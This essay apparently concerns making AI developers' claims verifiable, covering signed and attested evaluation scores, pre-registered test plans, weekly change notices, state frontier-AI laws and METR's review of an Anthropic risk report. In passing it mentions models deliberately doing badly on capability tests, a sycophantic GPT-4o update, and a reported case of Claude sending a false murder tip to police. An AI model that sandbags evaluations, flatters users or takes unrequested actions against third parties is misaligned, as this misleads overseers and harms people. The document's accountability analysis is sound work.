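An applicant who appeals can ask an auditor to compare the record with the original file and the logged list. If an employee had raised a score afterward, the signature check would fail. If the agency had used other rules, the hash of those rules would not match the list. The cleaning happens outside the protected hardware, so the auditor has to repeat it to make sure nobody removed a good paragraph.

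In April 2026, Bicakci chose protected hardware because zero-knowledge proofs required too much computation for models with tens of billions of weights. The November systems have weakened this argument for small numbers of applications.

The same kind of record could cover the safety tests in a system card. Larkspur could make the weights hash part of Lark 2's model name, run the tests in protected hardware and log the hash of the complete transcript. Outsiders could then confirm that the system the testers inspected was the one Larkspur released, and that nobody had removed anything from the transcript. Larkspur could also leave a copy of the model with a third party, to be published once it is no longer dangerous. Anyone could then check the copy's hash and rerun the tests, provided the software gives the same answers every time.

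### What a proven score leaves open

A proven score can still mislead. If Larkspur had trained Lark 2 on the test questions, the 98% would be real but a poor guide to how well the model answers new questions. Schnabl and colleagues keep the auditor's questions secret partly to prevent such cheating. They also mention models that deliberately do badly on tests. If Lark 2 deliberately answered chemistry questions badly in a test of dangerous skills, the hardware would still sign the low score.

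An accurately reported score can also measure the wrong thing. A test of single questions in English doesn't show whether Lark 2 would refuse the same request in Thai, or after an hour of friendly conversation. Bicakci makes a similar point about grants, where the hardware would accurately record the use of badly designed scoring rules.

The most important sentences in a system card are often judgments, such as rating a risk "low" or "very low". No test produces these ratings, so neither method could have shown which of the two alignment risk ratings in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 was right. Larkspur can sign such a judgment and link it to proven test results, but readers still have to decide whether the results support it.

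Developers can also leave out results they don't like. In an experiment by Schnabl and colleagues, the same 4-bit model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on a single general knowledge test in three runs on ordinary processors or protected hardware. The scores differed mainly because the model chose its words partly at random. A developer that signed all three runs could publish only the best one, and every check would pass. If it could also choose between tests, prompts and marking methods, it could probably report a much better result.

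### Naming the tests in advance

Larkspur could prevent some of this by logging a test plan before testing starts. The plan would give the hashes of the model, questions and marking program, the number of runs and a date for the results. If Larkspur announced three runs of each of six tests and published 17 results, anyone could see that one was missing. Larkspur could still add a test if a new danger emerged, but readers would see that it wasn't in the original plan.

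*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a protocol by Kang and colleagues in which the developer commits to its model before the client reveals the test questions, so the developer cannot adjust the model to fit them. The developer also puts down a deposit, which it loses if it fails to prove the promised accuracy or refuses to try.

A plan cannot reveal tests that Larkspur ran before writing it. Protected hardware can prove that a run took place, but not that it was the only one. Larkspur could try 40 public tests on its own machines, register the six that Lark 2 passed and then repeat them under attestation. The log would show that Lark 2 passed all six tests named in advance, but not that it had failed the other 34.

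Naming the tests in advance guards against a developer dropping results after announcing a test, but not against it choosing easy tests from the start. Someone else therefore has to choose at least some of the tests and keep the questions secret until Larkspur has committed to its model. Larkspur could then practice on similar questions, but not on the same ones. The auditor would need to follow the same rules, because an auditor that Larkspur pays might also prefer an easy test.

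## Rules and promises that fix when and where a developer must report

If a developer says in advance when and where it will report model changes, readers can notice a missing announcement, just as they can notice a missing test result when the developer named its tests in advance. If Larkspur has never said when or where it reports changes to Lark 2, nobody can tell whether its silence means that nothing has changed. A developer sets up a precommitted disclosure channel by deciding in advance where its statements will appear, what format they will take, which events require one and how soon it must be published, and by naming an officer who is responsible for the statements.

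### The parts of a channel

Larkspur's channel might look like this:

| Part | Larkspur's promise |
|---|---|
| Place | The page larkspur.example/notices, with a copy of each notice in a public log |
| Format | A signed file with fixed fields |
| Trigger | Any change to the weights, system prompt, safety filters, routing or numerical precision |
| Deadline | By the time the change takes effect, or within 24 hours of discovering an accidental change |
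| Responsible officer | The head of model releases, who signs every notice |

When a developer has to report model changes in a fixed place, readers have reason to doubt a statement that appears only elsewhere. If somebody claims on X that Larkspur has replaced Lark 2's weights, a reader can check Larkspur's notices page and doubt the post if the change isn't listed there. Readers of the April 2026 hoax about Claude Code's leaked source code couldn't check it this way.

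When a developer commits to a fixed deadline, a late report is evidence that it broke its commitment. OpenAI's release-note entry on GPT-5.2 Thinking's shorter working time is dated 25 days after the change. The company had promised to announce such changes but had not said how soon, so it could argue that it kept that promise. The same entry would have been late under Larkspur's rule.

Exceptions weaken both effects. If Larkspur's engineers often explain changes on social media before the notice appears, readers learn to accept statements from outside the channel, including forged ones. Staff can still post, as long as they link to a published notice.

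Larkspur also needs a rule for moving the channel. Otherwise an intruder who controls its X account could announce a "new official notices page" and send readers there. A safe rule would require Larkspur to announce any move at least 30 days ahead, through the old channel and signed with the old key.

### A weekly notice that nothing has changed

A channel that operates only when something happens is silent both when nothing has changed and when the developer is hiding a change. Larkspur can separate these cases by publishing a notice every Friday, whether or not it has news. The one for the week in which an engineer switched Lark 2 to 8-bit numbers might read:

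```
model name:           Lark 2
period:               March 7 to March 13, 2026
weights:              unchanged
system prompt:        unchanged
safety filters:       unchanged
routing:              unchanged
numerical precision:  unchanged
signed by:            head of model releases
next notice due:      March 20, 2026, 17:00 UTC
```

The last of the "unchanged" lines is false, because the switch happened on March 10. If the officer knew about it, signing would be a lie, which is riskier than saying nothing. If the engineer had told nobody, the officer would have signed a false notice in good faith. Larkspur can reduce this danger by having its release system fill in the fields from hashes of the files and settings in use. The system has to check throughout the week, because comparing two Fridays could miss a change as short as OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which lasted about four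 days.

If instead no notice has appeared by 17:00 on March 13, Larkspur has broken a promise, and anyone can prove it. The missing notice does not prove that Lark 2 changed, because the officer may be ill or the website may be down. How suspicious readers should be depends on how often Larkspur misses notices for such innocent reasons.

Suppose Larkspur has something to hide in 5% of weeks and skips the notice in 30% of those. In all other weeks, it misses the notice 2% of the time. The chance that a missing notice conceals something is then

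0.05 × 0.30 / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 44%.

If Larkspur innocently misses 10% of its notices, the same calculation gives about 14%. These inputs are invented, but in general, silence is informative only when the developer normally reports on time. Even at 14%, evaluators can use a missed deadline to decide when to run their own tests of the model.

### A precedent from the stock market

A rule called Regulation FD bars American companies from giving important information to some investors before others, so they already have to consider where they announce news. In July 2012 Reed Hastings, the chief executive of Netflix, wrote on his personal Facebook page that customers had watched more than a billion hours of video in June. Netflix had not told investors to look there for company news.

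The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, investigated and took no action. In its April 2013 report on the case, the SEC explained that a company may announce important news on social media if it has told investors beforehand which accounts it will use. Without that notice, an executive's personal page is unlikely to qualify, however many followers it has. The guidance deals with selective disclosure, but naming the accounts in advance also helps investors identify and ignore impostors.

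Naming an official channel in advance doesn't stop an intruder from posting false statements there, as happened with the SEC's own X account. On January 9, 2024, an intruder took over the phone number linked to the account, reset the password and announced that the SEC had approved exchange-traded funds holding bitcoin. The price of bitcoin jumped before the SEC's chair denied the news. The SEC approved the funds the next day. Six months before the attack, staff had asked X to switch off two-factor authentication after trouble logging in, and they had not switched it back on.

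People already knew that the account belonged to the SEC, so naming it in advance would not have helped. Readers who checked the SEC's website, where it publishes its decisions, would have found no approval. Larkspur should therefore publish its statements through a channel that requires its signing key, and use social media accounts only to direct readers there.

### When the law requires a report on a changed model

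Three US states have passed frontier AI laws that cover some of these parts. California's SB 53 came first. New York's governor signed an amendment to the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315, which uses "the same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

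All three apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

SB 53 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A system card can serve as the report. Laws in New York and Illinois use nearly the same wording. The laws therefore set a place, a trigger and a deadline for reporting, but the trigger is loose, and each large developer has to explain in its own safety framework how it decides that a modification is substantial.

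Because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to keep the framework vague. If it writes "we report every change to the system prompt", it risks a fine for any change it fails to report, a risk it can largely avoid by writing "we assess changes case by case" instead. It is also unclear whether a new system prompt, filter or router counts as modifying a model under these laws.

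The report doesn't have to explain what changed, either. It must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the involvement of outside evaluators. None of the laws requires a version number, a hash or a list of differences from the previous version.

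The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has stricter reporting rules for the models with the greatest risks. Signatories must update those models' risk reports when they have reason to think a change has undermined the conclusions. If the change is deliberate, they must finish the update before they put the changed model on the market. They also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. But the full reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may get only a summary.

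### Incidents, false statements and audits

The deadlines for reporting incidents are much firmer than the trigger for reporting changed models. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states allow only 24 hours. The EU code gives signatories 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm.

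However, few model changes would qualify as incidents under the state laws' narrow definition. It covers tampering with or theft of weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. None of the six model changes described earlier, including the sycophantic GPT-4o and the altered Grok prompt, seems to fit.

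Incident reports are also confidential. California collects them through a secure portal (described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*) and exempts them from public records requests. The public gets a yearly summary without names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. An evaluator could not use that summary to find out whether February's test of Lark 2 is still valid.

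The three states ban "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. If Larkspur falsely wrote that its system prompt had not changed, it would probably not violate these laws unless the prompt affected a catastrophic risk, such as help with chemical weapons. Only the state can seek fines, so a misled evaluator could not.

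| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a changed model | If "substantially modified", by release | Same | Same | Before release, if the change undermines the risk report |
| First incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Records | Redacted text, 5 years | Same | Same, and longer for audit reports | 10 years |
| Yearly compliance audit | No | No | From 2028 | No, but outside evaluators test many models |
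| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Same as New York | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Digital signing or public log | No | No | No | No |

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. New York considered outside audits as a remedy but dropped them from the final version of its law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

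The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

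This gives Illinois the best chance of catching a false statement, but the audit covers compliance with the law, not each changelog entry. The auditor would have grounds to ask for the March 10 records if Larkspur's framework promised a notice for every change in numerical precision, but might never ask for them if the framework didn't mention precision.

### How close the laws come to signing and logging

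None of the three state laws requires a developer to sign its statements digitally or enter them in a public log. The only signature in the Illinois law is the lead auditor's, on the audit report. The law does require the risk summaries to be in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". Software could then compare two versions, but the format doesn't make the files harder to alter.

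The EU code comes slightly closer. Its signatories agree to protect their documentation from unintended alteration and to keep earlier versions for ten years, but they can choose how. A developer could comply by using careful access controls that outsiders never see.

New York could require more reporting without a new law. The text introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) lets the responsible office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that help safety and transparency. Lawyers would need to determine whether this covers a signed, logged notice for every change, but such a rule would fit this wording better than it would fit the much narrower duties elsewhere in the act.

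The record-keeping rules would also be easy to strengthen. A developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. An official who asks for that text in the fourth year can't tell whether it is the original. If Larkspur published a commitment to the full text along with the redacted version, the official could hash the text Larkspur handed over and check it against the commitment.

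The federal position is less clear. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions during tests, including sending a false tip about a murder case to the Philadelphia police. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that White House officials then said AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models. The article cites no order or regulation and gives no deadline or penalty. Without a published text, the announcement is better evidence of what officials expect than of a legal duty. Notifying affected parties would also not amount to public notice.

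A federal rule could eventually replace some of the state duties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois will accept compliance with designated federal requirements instead of its own, if the federal ones are at least as strict on incidents, catastrophic risks and audits.

### What developers have proposed and promised

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a July 2025 proposal for a transparency law, covers most parts of a channel. A developer would publish its safety framework on a public website "registered to and maintained by the AI company", which fixes the place. The developer would also name a corporate officer with primary responsibility for the framework, keep old versions for at least five years, and briefly identify and justify every redaction. New York and Illinois require large developers to file the names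 of contact people with a state office, but none of the three state laws makes a named officer accountable for public statements.

The proposal calls for a new system card only when a developer releases a model or adds "a substantial and new capability". The accompanying post, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), refers to a model that the developer has "substantially revised". Weakening a safety filter adds no capability, so the proposal's wording would not cover it, but the post's might. The proposal also gives developers 30 days to correct a violation. That is reasonable for a clerical error, but the correction for a brief model change could arrive after the developer has reversed the change.

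Anthropic argues that a law would keep companies from withdrawing disclosures that are now voluntary. This is a sound reason to put promises into law, because each of the voluntary promises described earlier falls short of a full channel:

- Google's two weeks' notice before a "latest" name moves has a trigger and a deadline, but an email is not a public record.
- OpenAI's promise to announce even "subtle" updates to ChatGPT's models has a broad trigger but no deadline.
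- Anthropic's promise of fixed weights does not cover the router or filters, and its published system prompts leave out some versions in use.
- xAI's published Grok prompts have a fixed place and a history of revisions, but the company has not always kept them complete.

Incident notices are even less predictable. Anthropic posts them on its status page in a set format, but its first notice about the August 2025 routing bug appeared about a month after the bug did. None of these promises requires a regular statement when nothing has changed.

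### Surveys of what developers publish

In the survey that found 947 different section titles, Mamirov and colleagues also measured how complete developers' documents are. Of the 100 Hugging Face model cards, more than 90% described the model's architecture and about 65% mentioned safety evaluations, though many did so only briefly. Usage information alone appeared under 97 different titles.

The researchers then built an automated scorer. It searches public sources for each topic on their list, and three language models separately classify the coverage as detailed, superficial or absent, with the majority determining the result. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3, so cost is no obstacle to checking whether documents exist.

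Their scoring system gives little weight to changes. Version number, release date and version history together count for 3.5 points out of 100, so a developer could score 96.5 without saying which version its system card describes. Mamirov and colleagues also write that major updates rarely lead to new documentation. This fits the cases described earlier, but their survey does not measure it because they examined each document only once. Measuring it would require saving the documents every week and comparing the edits with detected changes in the models.

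The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, covers different questions. Its December 2025 edition gave 13 companies scores out of 100, based partly on information the companies supplied. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The drop in the average overstates any decline in openness, because the researchers had made the questions harder and added companies.

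xAI's results show how little a single transparency score means. Mamirov and colleagues gave the company about 80%, in the same month in which the index gave it 14. Their scorer rewards public documents that discuss refusals, deception and dangerous capabilities, while the index also asks about training data, computing power and how people use the models. Neither score shows whether the documents are true.

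The Midas Project, a watchdog organization, monitors AI companies' policy pages for unannounced edits. In early 2025 it noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website a set of voluntary commitments made to the Biden administration in 2023. Anthropic then said it still stood by them. This kind of tracking can catch an edit after the fact, but only if the group saved the right page beforehand. It also yields individual cases rather than an estimate of how often companies edit their documents without notice.

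### An accurate sentence that told readers too little

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page document about the dangers of its models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the public version estimated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic gave a fuller private version to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two"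 would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy had an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A reader who relied on "not yet by a factor of 2" would have thought the question more settled than Anthropic did.

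The public sentence was genuine and defensible as written. If Anthropic had signed, logged and published it on time, it would have passed every check. METR could correct the sentence's emphasis only because METR had seen the private version.

The correction took a lot of work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic on this review and a companion assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and held about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. These figures measure how fast the models improve, which is related to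 the speed of research but not the same.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers can reanalyze the public test scores, but they can't judge whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusion. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so its absence is more serious.

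METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Its assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a useful model for a developer's own notices, because readers at least learn where the gaps are. Earlier terms were weaker. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the same report's section on misalignment for METR, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it made no redactions.

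The reviews also show why hashes matter for documents that change. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3. It expected the public version to match the March one "in content, though not necessarily in exact wording", so the public might never see the exact text METR reviewed. If METR had published a hash of each version it read, readers could have checked whether Anthropic later published either one unchanged.

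Regular reports can also bring out facts that no incident would have exposed. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been skeptical of these reports, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they reveal a lot that the company did not have to disclose, assuming it isn't leaving out the worst. Weekly notices alone would not have exposed the gap, since Anthropic did not know about it, but a scheduled report can make a company look for such problems.

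### Cost, secrets and too many notices

Mamirov and colleagues point out that good documentation requires work from engineers, safety staff and communications teams, who normally work separately. Coordinating them is a real burden for a full risk report, but marking five parts of the service "changed" or "unchanged" takes almost no writing if the release system does it. Larkspur could publish the short notice for every change and reserve the long report for changes that might affect its safety claims. Lawmakers could also limit the duty to large developers, as they already do with safety frameworks.

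Trade secrets are a weaker objection to short notices than to full explanations, because rivals learn little from a notice such as "routing: changed". The timing of notices could reveal more, as it can with log entries, but issuing them on a fixed weekly schedule hides most of that information.

Security sometimes justifies a delay. If Larkspur is repairing a filter that users have learned to evade, a detailed notice could show others how to evade it before the repair reaches every region. Larkspur could immediately publish "safety filters: changed, details by April 10" and log a commitment to the details. The delay needs a limit that Larkspur can't extend on its own. Apple's 90-day limit for publishing its server software would be too long for most chatbot changes, but it shows that a large company can accept a limit.

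The hardest objection to answer is that there would be too many notices, because a large service may change many times a day and readers would soon stop looking. Narrower triggers would reduce the number of notices, but a developer that reports only "substantial" changes has to predict their effects, which OpenAI failed to do with GPT-4o. A threshold based on traffic would miss changes that affect few requests. For example, a rule that covered only changes affecting at least 1% of requests would have exempted the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03%.

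A better rule would require developers to record every change and use the expected effect only to decide how prominently to announce it. Software can scan hundreds of short entries a week and alert evaluators to the few that concern models they have tested. Everyone else can read the Friday summary. If Larkspur misjudges a change as trivial, the entry is still there when users begin to complain.
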